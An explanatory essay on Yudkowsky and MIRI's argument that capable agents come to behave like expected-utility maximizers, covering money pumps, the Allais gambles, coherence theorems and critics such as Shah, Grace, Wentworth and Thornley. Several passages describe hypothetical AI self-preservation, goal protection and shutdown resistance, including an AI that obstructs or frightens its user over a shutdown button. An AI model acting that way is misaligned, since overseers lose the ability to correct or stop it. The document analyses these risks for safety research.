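# Yudkowsky and MIRI's case that capable agents come to look like expected-utility maximizers

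## What Yudkowsky and MIRI claim about capable agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives an overview.

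An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a program. Yudkowsky argues that the pressures that make an agent capable also remove the ways it defeats its own purposes. Once those are gone, he says, a very capable agent will look to an observer as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. These terms come from economics and decision theory.

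### Utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to a dry picnic, 4 to lunch at home and 0 to a wet picnic. With a 30% chance of rain, the picnic has an expected utility of 7, so the agent goes out. With a 70% chance, the picnic's expected utility drops to 3, so the agent stays in. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that chooses as if it were picking the option with the highest expected utility, however it actually arrives at its choices. An agent's preferences and beliefs are coherent if they fit a single utility function and probability assignment.

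A dominated strategy is a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences among gambles fit expected utility. They used four axioms:

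- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: a preference between two gambles does not change when each is mixed, with the same probability, with the same third gamble.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

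An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If there are finitely many outcomes, we can construct this function by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, we can then replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with its equivalent, which leaves a single gamble between the best and the worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in this final gamble is the expected utility of the original one. The scale is arbitrary, since multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, changes no choice.

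Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about losing money. Yet Arbital, an explanatory website for which Yudkowsky wrote many pages on AI, describes such theorems in *Coherence theorems* as showing that an agent must be viewable as consistent in some way or else suffer a penalty. Some results on the page's list do have that form. For instance, Dutch book arguments show that a bettor whose odds violate the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, or refuse bets that together guarantee a gain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result needs separate arguments to show that an agent that violates an axiom will follow a dominated strategy. Critics dispute those arguments, especially for the completeness axiom.

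### From self-improvement to the appearance of coherence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro brought this reasoning into the debate on AI. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement leads systems to converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In a talk that year, published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he explained why one economic model should fit systems as different as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers. He argued that a self-improving system tries to repair whatever exposes it to loss or death, and that these repairs lead every starting design to the same small class of rational agents. His example of such a loss was an agent with circular preferences among three Californian cities, which wastes its money on taxis between them.

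Omohundro derived four drives from the argument: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. According to the abstract of a follow-up paper, which Self-Aware Systems (2007) posted that November, almost all such systems will also protect their utility functions from modification, though some exceptional ones will want to change them.

Unlike Omohundro's argument, Yudkowsky's version in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* treats self-improvement as only one of several sources of pressure toward coherence. Its conclusion is also about how the agent appears, rather than about its architecture.

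Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that incoherent agents, meaning those that violate the standard constraints on preference and belief, can make sequences of choices that leave them plainly worse off. To define "worse off" for an agent whose preferences conflict, he supposes that it also has at least one orderly preference, for money or for something money buys. The taxi passenger ends up back in the same city with less cash, which counts as a loss however inconsistent the passenger's preferences among cities are.

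Optimization then removes the behaviour, even if nobody sets out to make the agent rational, because a particular visible loss is enough to prompt a correction. A goal-seeking agent may notice that it has wasted money and change its behaviour. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, would favour a policy that kept the money, and so would selection for evolutionary fitness. Programmers who saw their AI riding in circles would want to fix it. The pressure must be strong and general, however, and the better alternative must take little computation to find. Yudkowsky concedes that some training process might produce advanced cognition and still leave one kind of incoherence in place, but the agent's own efforts at improvement would then have to leave it in place as well.

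The condition about how much computation is needed is there because no real agent can be perfectly coherent. Under the laws of probability, "A and B" can never be more probable than A, and every logical truth has probability 1, however long its proof. No physical system has enough computing power to follow these laws in every case. For example, an agent asked how likely it is that some mathematical statement A is true might answer 0.3. If it is then asked about A together with B, a lemma that helps to prove A, considering B might raise its answer to 0.6. An observer who recorded both answers could object that the conjunction got a higher probability than one of its parts, even though the agent never compared the two numbers.

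Yudkowsky sees two ways to defend the thesis. The first is that advanced agents may strictly obey some weaker standard of rationality suited to limited reasoners. He finds this plausible, but nobody has a full account of the standard. In practice he therefore relies on the second, that people will be unable to name in advance any specific large violation an advanced agent will commit. He argues that the agent can also work out any mistake that humans can work out beforehand, and that if the mistake is serious enough to be worth noticing, the agent has reason to remove it.

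The thesis is modest in some respects. An agent can fit it without containing a table of utilities or ever calculating an expectation. The agent can still make errors that only a better reasoner than a human could foresee, and errors that show up in hindsight. It could also keep a predictable quirk that never leaves it worse off.

Yudkowsky's next step is less secure: because we cannot predict an agent's specific violations of coherence, he reasons about the agent as if it were coherent. He acknowledges that this is an assumption and knows of no relevant case where it fails. But being unable to predict which errors a system will make is a poor reason to expect none. A club chess player cannot predict which mistake a stronger player will make, but would be wrong to assume that the stronger player will play flawlessly.

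### Yudkowsky's own caveats

Yudkowsky thinks it highly probable that at least some highly optimized minds in the large space of possible designs would depart systematically even from the weaker standard. He also allows that a method superior to probability theory and decision theory may exist, since humans have not been around long enough to rule it out. But that possibility doesn't help anyone predict a particular folly, because they would have to know the method and show that it led to something like the taxi rides.

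Another exception is a powerful system that has undergone little optimization. Developers might build one by running known algorithms with a great deal of computing power and somehow preventing the system from modifying itself or creating other agents.

Given these exceptions, he advises against forecasts that portray advanced AI as visibly and specifically incoherent, but also against safe development methods that depend on coherence without further safeguards. If an incoherent design would help with safety, developers might manage to build one, but they would have to counter the pressures toward coherence from both training and the agent itself.

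Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) argue for the premise about optimization on a separate page, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*. They give two reasons, either of which would be enough. Practical routes to powerful agents tend to involve strong and general optimization, and powerful agents would go on to optimize themselves. Yudkowsky gave the premise alone a probability of 75%. Someone who accepted that figure and gave the remaining steps together 80% would reach the conclusion by this route with a probability of 60%. The estimate is also hard to interpret because the page doesn't specify how to measure "highly optimized". Many well-known algorithms are highly optimized in the ordinary sense, yet the page's own counterexample runs on known algorithms.

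### Coherence in the argument for AI risk

MIRI's wider argument starts from the claim that capable agents pursue outcomes coherently. MIRI adds that almost any outcome is easier to secure if the agent has more resources and nobody can shut it down or change its goals. It concludes that a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong goals is dangerous.

Yudkowsky defended much of this in September 2021 in a series of written conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, which Soares moderated. He asked readers not to present any point in them as his main one, because what he argues depends on where the other person gets stuck. In the first transcript, Ngo asked how far the dangerous properties depend on explicit reasoning about utility functions. Yudkowsky replied that explicit reflection is a possible later stage, and that before then an agent trained on hard enough problems has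 to learn, in his words, to "stop stepping on your own feet". His example was a trader who trades five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday and then exchanges the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. He argued that training that removes such losses makes the small parts of a mind consistent with one another, and that these local consistencies add up without a central mechanism to enforce the result. He compared this to photons lining up in a laser.

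On Arbital, Yudkowsky had claimed only that capable agents appear coherent. Here he went further and claimed that a system's power comes from its coherence. He described the agent's thinking as an imperfect shadow of a higher structure, utility, which has "a dozen mathematical spotlights" pointing at it.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion, Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky instead forecast that an AI trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on features of outcomes and on possible futures, and by default will roughly multiply the two to divide limited resources among conflicting plans. Ngo said that he had asked for past successes. Yudkowsky answered that these are so familiar that no one counts them as successes: people want some things more than others, and act on what they expect to happen. He also cited the Apollo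 programme, in which humans reached the Moon even though evolution had shaped their brains on the savanna.

Ngo made the stronger argument in this exchange. Humans and natural selection are the only two major examples of general optimization available, so a theory as deep as Yudkowsky thinks this one is should have led to an unexpected finding about humans. Yudkowsky did not claim to be as certain as he would be about physics. He said that if the question had been about thermodynamics, he would have called the alternatives perpetual motion machines and ended the debate.

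Ngo also drew a parallel with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. Yudkowsky had stressed that idea in 2008, but AI abilities then grew a great deal without it. Yudkowsky replied that his reasoning about self-improvement had been sound and that a different route to capability had come first. Ngo saw the same problem in the argument that consequentialism (choosing actions for their outcomes) leads to catastrophe, which also assumes that nothing else happens first. Yudkowsky agreed that one should state such premises explicitly.

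The online supplement to the 2025 book relies less on utility functions. In its *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost any goal gives an agent reason to keep that goal unchanged. An AI that wants titanium cubes expects fewer cubes if somebody makes it want something else. They extend the point to AIs with complex and evolving preferences, which would want those preferences to evolve in their own way. They add that real AIs will not have utility functions that programmers can set at will, and compare the formalism to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope.

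In their exercise, a button switches an AI from the utility function U₁, "follow user instruction", to U₂, roughly "shut down cleanly". An AI that maximizes U₁ has reason to keep the button unpressed. If the designer instead uses a combined function V, equal to U₁ while the button is unpressed and to U₂ afterwards, the AI favours whichever branch has the higher expected score. It therefore either obstructs the user or frightens the user into pressing the button. Because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, the designer can adjust U₁ and U₂ until their expected scores are equal. But the first setback lowers the expected U₁ score, and the AI then tries to get the button pressed.

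MIRI ran workshops with mathematicians on how to make an agent corrigible, meaning disposed to cooperate with correction, and nobody found a good solution. Another part of the supplement, reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, argues that the difficulty comes from problem-solving itself, because the kind of thinking that gets around a technical obstacle will also get around a programmer's restriction.

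Much of this chain would hold for incoherent agents. An agent with circular preferences among pizzas still does better with more money. An agent has reason to seek resources as long as it plans skilfully towards results in the world. Yudkowsky made this point to Ngo with an imaginary time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind, but its outputs would still include killing the programmers if that led to more paperclips. The basic case for resisting correction also holds for incoherent agents, as the passage on evolving preferences shows. The claim that the goals will be wrong is separate and concerns what training instils.

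Ngo imagined an AI that does good scientific work for hours or days but loses the thread over a week or a month, because nobody trained it to persist. One could equally hope for an AI with a blind spot about its off switch. The coherence argument is a reason not to count on such flaws where they leave the agent worse off and strong optimization continues. The shutdown puzzle also depends on coherence, more heavily than the comparison with physics exercises suggests. Each repair above fails because the AI ranks the two branches by expected utility, and an agent with incomplete preferences might not rank them at all. Yudkowsky had met the general form of this reply. He told Ngo that people concede the failures and then propose an agent without explicit utilities. He answered that the structures causing the trouble are the same ones that let the agent do useful work.

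Coherence alone is also not enough for the argument, which needs the premise that the agent cares about results that more resources would advance. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem places no limit on what an agent wants. A utility function can reward keeping promises or sitting still, and any behaviour fits some utility function, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah has objected. Yudkowsky bases the premise on the work that people will want done. He argues that a plan that achieves something difficult is a path to an outcome, whatever kind of system produces it. Ngo objected that a system could describe plans for hypothetical situations without pursuing any goal itself. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but replied that such a planner is one line of code away from the dangerous kind.

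## Circular trades and the Allais gambles: what money pumps show

Yudkowsky works through the main examples for the coherence argument in his Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In the first, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers free swaps, first to onion and then to mushroom. The diner accepts both and ends up with the original slice and one penny less.

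This only works on a diner who treats each offer as the last. Someone who knows the whole sequence can see that taking the onion leads back to mushroom, and will stop at pineapple. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a pump that also works on people who think ahead. In the pizza version, the diner starts with a mushroom slice and gets up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading. The first offer is to keep the mushroom for a penny, the second is to swap it for onion, and the third is to swap it for pineapple. A diner who refuses all three keeps the mushroom for free.

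The diner reasons backwards. At the third offer, the diner would choose pineapple over mushroom, so refusing onion at the second offer would lead to pineapple. The diner prefers onion to pineapple and would therefore accept the second offer, so refusing the first would lead to onion. Because the diner prefers mushroom to onion, the diner accepts the first offer and pays the penny.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator who has a budget of $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he funds one programme at $600,000 per life and rejects another at $400,000 per life, he could save more people by moving money from the first to the second. If no such move would save more lives, his choices look as if he put a single price on a life, though he does not care about money and may never have thought of such a price. The result is only approximate when some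 options are too large for the remaining budget.

Yudkowsky argues for the laws of probability in the same way. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. A trader offers them 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept it and give up one apple for a certain 0.8.

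### The Allais gambles

Few people would defend the pizza cycle. Many would defend the choices that the French economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. Yudkowsky uses a slightly simplified version with two pairs of gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 2A | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2B | 45% | 0% | 55% |

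Most people prefer 1A to 1B, and most people in a separate group prefer 2B to 2A. Either preference is reasonable on its own, because a person's second million may do much less for them than the first, but holding both is inconsistent with maximizing expected utility.

Because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, we can set u($0) = 0. The two preferences then require:

1A over 1B: u($1M) > 0.9 × u($5M)

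2B over 2A: 0.45 × u($5M) > 0.5 × u($1M)

Doubling both sides of the second line gives 0.9 × u($5M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first. No utility function fits both choices, however cautious the person is. The choices conflict because each gamble in the second pair is a 50% chance of playing the matching gamble in the first pair, and nothing otherwise. Independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, requires the same preference in both pairs.

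To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two positions, A and B, which starts at A. In one minute he will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets gamble 1A or 1B, depending on the switch.

Before the toss, the player is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B. They prefer 2B, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. The player now has to choose between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million. They prefer the certain million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back. They have paid two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the coin had landed heads, they would have lost one cent and won nothing, so leaving the switch alone would have been better either way.

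A player who thinks ahead will foresee the second payment and refuse the first. But this player still loses money in a slightly different game. Suppose the switch starts at B, the player can move it for free after the toss, and someone offers beforehand to lock it at B for a penny. The player expects to move it to A if the coin lands tails and, before the toss, doesn't want that to happen, so they pay for the lock. They could have had the same gamble for free by leaving the switch at B.

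Gustafsson (2020) gives a more careful argument in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, using Allais's original gambles. People prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose a fair coin decides which of these two choices a person faces, and the preferred option in each carries a small fee. The person pays the fee whichever way the coin lands. Together, these choices give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus the fee. The two rejected options give the same chances without the fee.

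The argument's dominance principle is only that one gamble is better than another if it replaces every outcome with a better one that is equally likely. The argument does not assume that people should ignore risk, and Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends the Allais choices, accepts a stronger principle. Gustafsson does assume that a rational person follows their own preferences at every choice. He also needs notably stronger assumptions to defend the version of independence in the standard axioms for expected utility.

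People often explain the Allais choices by the value of certainty. Yudkowsky agrees that certainty helps people plan, but the player has only a minute before the toss, which is too short to plan much. He also grants that feeling certain has some value, and that feelings about probabilities do not fit the expected-utility formalism. But by his calculation, the player should take the gamble in both pairs if the extra $4 million would improve their life at least one-ninth as much as the first million. In his view, someone who would benefit that much but takes the certain million anyway gives up a great deal for one minute of comfort. That is sensible advice about money, but it does not show that a person who values the comfort that highly has made a mistake.

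### Wald's complete class theorem

In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes these examples as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not as proofs. For the real argument that an agent needs expected utility, he refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he does not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration.

Wald's theorem is about rules for choosing an action based on evidence when the true state of the world is unknown. Each rule has an average loss in each possible state. One rule dominates another if its average loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Under certain technical conditions, every undominated rule minimizes expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. These conditions hold, for example, when there are finitely many states and actions and the chooser may randomize.

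Suppose someone has no evidence about the weather and must decide what to take on a walk. Going without an umbrella means a loss of 0 if it stays dry and 10 if it rains, while carrying one means a loss of 2 either way. A thin raincoat means a loss of 1.5 if it stays dry and 7 if it rains. Tossing a coin between the first two options gives an average loss of 1 if it stays dry and 6 if it rains, both lower than the raincoat's. The raincoat is therefore not the best choice at any probability of rain. Anyone who avoids dominated options here will act as if they had assigned some probability to rain.

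Wald's theorem, however, assumes that every outcome has a place on one numerical scale of losses, so preferences among outcomes are complete and transitive from the start. It also treats an even chance of losing 10 or 2 as equivalent to losing 6. Someone who makes the Allais choices rejects this kind of averaging over known chances. The theorem therefore supports acting as if one had probabilities, but it gives no independent reason to reject the Allais choices.

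### Whether every behaviour maximizes something

All of these arguments depend on how we describe the outcomes. A player who makes the Allais choices could say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply winning nothing. If these are two different outcomes, the algebra no longer produces a contradiction.

Rohin Shah's objection generalizes this move. He treats an outcome as the whole history of the world, including everything the agent does. A utility function can then give the agent 1 point whenever it takes the action it in fact takes after a given history, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes this function perfectly, whatever its behaviour. The diner with circular preferences might want the history in which they pay a penny and see three pizzas. A robot that twitches at random also counts as an expected-utility maximizer.

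In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) illustrates the objection with an example before answering it. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where they started, but no one would call this a money pump, because the traveller wanted to visit Paris.

Shah concludes that we cannot predict anything about an agent's behaviour just from its coherence. He points out that in a world without uncertainty, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require little more than transitive preferences. It would be strange if transitivity alone implied that AI will be dangerous. Shah does think people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but he bases this on facts about people and training methods rather than on the theorems.

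John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replies that Shah's construction leaves out the assumption that gives the theorems content, which is that there are resources, such as money or energy, that the agent can use to get other things it wants. For the hospital administrator, money is such a resource, since he values it only for the lives it saves. We can infer that an agent prefers X to Y if it spends resources to get from Y to X, and it has wasted resources if it could have reached the same result by spending less. Wentworth suggests that the theorems should also apply to bacteria, which have to use energy efficiently as they search for food.

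This reply adds the premise that the agent has some resource it does not want to waste and has no intrinsic preference about how it spends it. Shah accepts that the premise is often obviously true of a particular system, but it is harder to justify for all intelligent systems. Wentworth justifies it by arguing that agents with a significant effect on the world will generally find resources useful, though he acknowledges that the theorems do not establish this.

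Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, gives a different reply. She argues that although an outside observer can rationalize any behaviour, an agent may have real internal preferences that its behaviour thwarts. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once its couple agrees.

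Her example of an incoherent AI is an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership no better than the original $5 one. The assistant may have wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change.

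Like Yudkowsky, Grace expects an incoherent agent to be pushed to change both by itself and by its designers or a selection process. She also expects pressure from competition with more coherent agents. She thinks the corrected agent will resemble the original. For example, an agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a passion for one elaborate sequence of trades. She thinks agents that become more coherent this way will usually also pursue their goals more effectively.

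This works only if the agent has something like preferences that are distinct from its behaviour, and someone or something can notice the conflict and is motivated to fix it. Grace does not claim that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She adds that we may not learn much about computers from this comparison, since they have quickly done other things that took humans that long.

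Yudkowsky's own reply to Shah is that if training scores an AI on later results, it will penalize going in circles, even if some strange utility function would reward it. This is a good reason to expect the AI to be coherent about whatever the training measures. Like the other two replies, it replaces the claim that coherence alone has consequences with an empirical claim about the kinds of agents that people or nature will produce.

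### Sticking to the plan

The player in the switch game pays the second penny because their preference changes once the coin has landed. They could instead refuse to act on the new preference. Philosophers call this resolute choice, a term from Edward McClennen's work on decisions over time. A resolute player picks the best plan for the whole game in advance and carries it out. They pay one penny to move the switch to B and leave it there after tails. That penny buys something they wanted, a 45% chance of $5 million, and they don't pay a second one to undo it.

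Defenders of resolute choice escape the argument by rejecting a premise of a theorem by the economist Peter Hammond. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Hammond modelled decisions as trees, with branches for the agent's choices, chance events and uncertain facts about the world. He showed that an agent must obey independence if its behaviour is "consequentialist" and consistent across such trees. If continuity is also assumed, the agent must maximize expected utility.

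Hammond uses the word to mean that at each point of choice the agent considers only what is still possible from there, which is not how Yudkowsky and Ngo used it in their debate. In the switch example, a player who prefers 1A to 1B and has seen the coin land tails must therefore choose A, as they would if offered 1A or 1B from the start. Consistency requires their plan before the toss to match what they will do, so they must also plan on A. Before the toss the options are 2A and 2B, so planning on A means choosing 2A over 2B, as independence requires. Hammond later derived independence from the requirement that an agent avoid consequences it would predictably regret.

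*On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March 2026, argues that these premises are sufficient for avoiding exploitation but not necessary. An agent can keep its plans consistent while giving up consequentialism in Hammond's sense. The post compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for two thousand years before they found consistent geometries without it. It defends the Allais choices as a sensible response to the whole gamble. In the first pair, choosing 1B means giving up 1A's guaranteed million, while in the second pair neither option guarantees anything. The post concludes that expected utility is a bad description of humans, current AI systems and possible superintelligences.

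The post also cites ergodicity economics as support. This approach, associated with the physicist Ole Peters, evaluates gambles by how fast they make wealth grow over time. When each bet multiplies a person's wealth, the best strategy for long-run growth maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. But commenters pointed out that someone who does this has a utility function, the logarithm, and obeys independence. The right bet can change with the kind of gamble on offer, but the person's ranking of probability distributions over final wealth stays the same, so the example does not help the case against the axiom.

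The main reply to resolute choice concerns the moment after the coin lands tails, when the player can have a certain million and would take it if the choice had come to them in any other way. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a resolute player who sticks to the plan either acts against their own preference, which looks irrational, or has changed their preference to match the plan. In the second case, the player no longer has the original preferences, so they have not shown that it is rational to keep them.

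The 2026 post answers that the preference was always about the whole plan and never changes. This avoids the dilemma, but it means the player turns down a guaranteed million because of what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. Gustafsson holds that what it is rational for an agent to choose does not depend on parts of the decision tree the agent can no longer reach. The post compares resolute choice to keeping a commitment that has become burdensome, which people do not usually consider irrational. But a promise normally gives other people a reason to expect something, and nobody is relying on the player to leave the switch at B.

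Wlodek Rabinowicz took a position between these two in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). He agreed that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argued that people can be rational without being resolute, because rationality applies to each action separately. He also questioned whether being exploitable always proves that someone is irrational.

The sequel to the March post, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026), makes a more limited claim. It treats how an agent evaluates gambles and how its plans bind its later choices as interdependent. Someone who rejects expected utility need not be incoherent, but must accept a drawback elsewhere, such as committing to plans they may later want to revise. Each remedy protects only against the failure it addresses.

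Even this more limited claim is a problem for Yudkowsky's thesis. He argues that optimization makes agents coherent by removing visible losses, but a resolute agent can violate independence without suffering the loss in the switch game. Training that punished only such losses could therefore produce either a resolute agent or an expected-utility maximizer. This should not reassure developers much, because an agent that carries out its plans whatever happens along the way could be even harder to interrupt.

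## A pizza for two: do subagents merge into one maximizer?

The diner with circular preferences and the player in the switch game have a preference in every choice they face. The completeness axiom of expected utility requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. But an agent might be unable to rank some options and still trade sensibly.

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines an agent that likes pepperoni or mushroom pizza better than plain cheese, and a pizza with both toppings best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Nobody can pump money out of this agent, because its trades never lead in a circle. Yet no utility function over pizzas fits its behaviour. If one topping had a higher utility, the agent would swap the other for it. If both had the same utility, it would be willing to swap either way for free.

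The agent could be a committee of two people, each with a veto. One cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushroom. Their scores are (0, 0) for cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both toppings, and the committee refuses any swap that lowers either score. Wentworth calls the members subagents, meaning parts of a larger system that have their own preferences and a say in what it does. With enough members, such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. The vetoes are essential because three people who each have a consistent ranking can still produce the circular preferences of Yudkowsky's diner if they decide by majority vote.

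Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Markets are very hard to pump, but how a market responds to an offer depends on who holds the wealth, which can't be inferred from prices. Suppose Alice's utility from *p* peppers and *m* mushrooms is 2 ln *p* + ln *m*, and Bob's is ln *p* + 2 ln *m*. At a price of three peppers per mushroom, Alice wants to hold six peppers for every mushroom she owns, and Bob wants to hold one and a half. An outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he refuses, even though the market price is the same.

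Wentworth suspected that humans are also closer to a committee than to a single maximizer, because what people want often depends on how they got where they are. His argument covered only choices without uncertainty.

### Two trades that a market refuses

Soares disputed the lesson about markets in conversations with Wentworth, which he later wrote up as a dialogue. He conceded that an agent can be impossible to pump and still lack a utility function, and that he had sometimes blurred the difference. The argument also requires that the agent not pass up guaranteed gains. Suppose an agent refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper or a pepper for two mushrooms. It has lost nothing, but it would have gained a mushroom by accepting both trades. Soares expects the most powerful AI systems to take such gains.

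Wentworth replied with two trades offered to a market. In one, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have had as many mushrooms as before. Alice could then have given Bob one pepper, leaving each of them a pepper ahead.

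Wentworth took this as proof that a group of agents is not itself an agent. Soares thought it proved only that Alice and Bob were bad at making deals. He argued that people who want peppers and understand the situation will find a way to accept both trades, and may not need to pay each other. Suppose, for example, that a coin toss decides whether the market is offered a trade in which Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the same trade with the roles reversed. If they agree beforehand to accept either, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

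This deal is harder for Alice and Bob to keep than the one about peppers, because one of them will end up a dollar poorer. They also need some shared idea of what is fair. They cannot just maximize the sum of their utilities, because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary.

Wentworth found this partly persuasive but still argued that the pancreas and the thalamus do not make side deals over the body's energy, and that many traders in real markets fail to make such deals too. Anyone describing humans, bacteria or markets must therefore account for the gains they fail to capture. Soares agreed, but replied that it is no coincidence that artificial intelligence threatens humanity and pancreases do not. The disagreement was by then empirical, about how well the parts of a capable system can make and keep agreements.

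### A contract between two vetoes

In 2023 Wentworth changed his mind. He and David Lorell argued that subagents with vetoes have reason to sign contracts that turn them into a single maximizer. To see how, suppose Alice and Bob share a pizza every evening and have these utilities:

| Pizza | Alice | Bob | 2 × Alice + Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 | 5 |

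On 60% of evenings Alice and Bob get a mushroom pizza and may swap it for anchovy. On the other 40% they get anchovy and may swap it for pepperoni. Alice vetoes the first swap and Bob the second, so they eat mushroom 60% of the time and anchovy 40%.

Under the contract, each gives up a veto. Alice allows her swap on two out of three mushroom evenings, chosen at random, and Bob always allows his. They now eat mushroom on 20% of evenings, anchovy on 40% and pepperoni on 40%. They eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on some evenings, which both of them prefer. Alice's average utility rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and Bob's from 0.8 to 1.2.

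The pair now acts like one person with the utilities in the last column. This person prefers pepperoni to mushroom or anchovy and is indifferent between those two, so chance can decide between them. Other terms would give Alice and Bob different weights. As long as the members have expected utilities and can randomize, any plan they can't all improve on maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Wald's complete class theorem uses the same geometry.

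Wentworth and Lorell flag several assumptions. The subagents must have the same beliefs. If Alice thought that anchovy would arrive on only 20% of evenings, she would expect the contract to lower her average from 0.8 to about 0.67, and she would refuse to sign. Each subagent must also judge an offer only by its immediate result, and bargaining must not break down over how to divide the gains.

Keeping the contract is also difficult. Once a mushroom pizza is on the table, Alice would do better that evening by using her veto. She may hold back because she expects many more evenings with Bob, or because something enforces the agreement. Otherwise, like the resolute player in the switch game, she has to carry out a plan she would now do better to abandon. Someone who uses the switch game to defend independence therefore has to explain why subagents can bind themselves when the player cannot.

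### Preferential gaps

A few months before the contract appeared, the philosopher Elliott Thornley had challenged the coherence argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), written as EJT. He argued that no theorem shows that agents must either be representable as expected-utility maximizers or follow dominated strategies. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Wald's shows this, and Dutch book arguments concern only beliefs. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for three of the axioms assume the fourth, completeness, so much of the case for expected utility depends on it.

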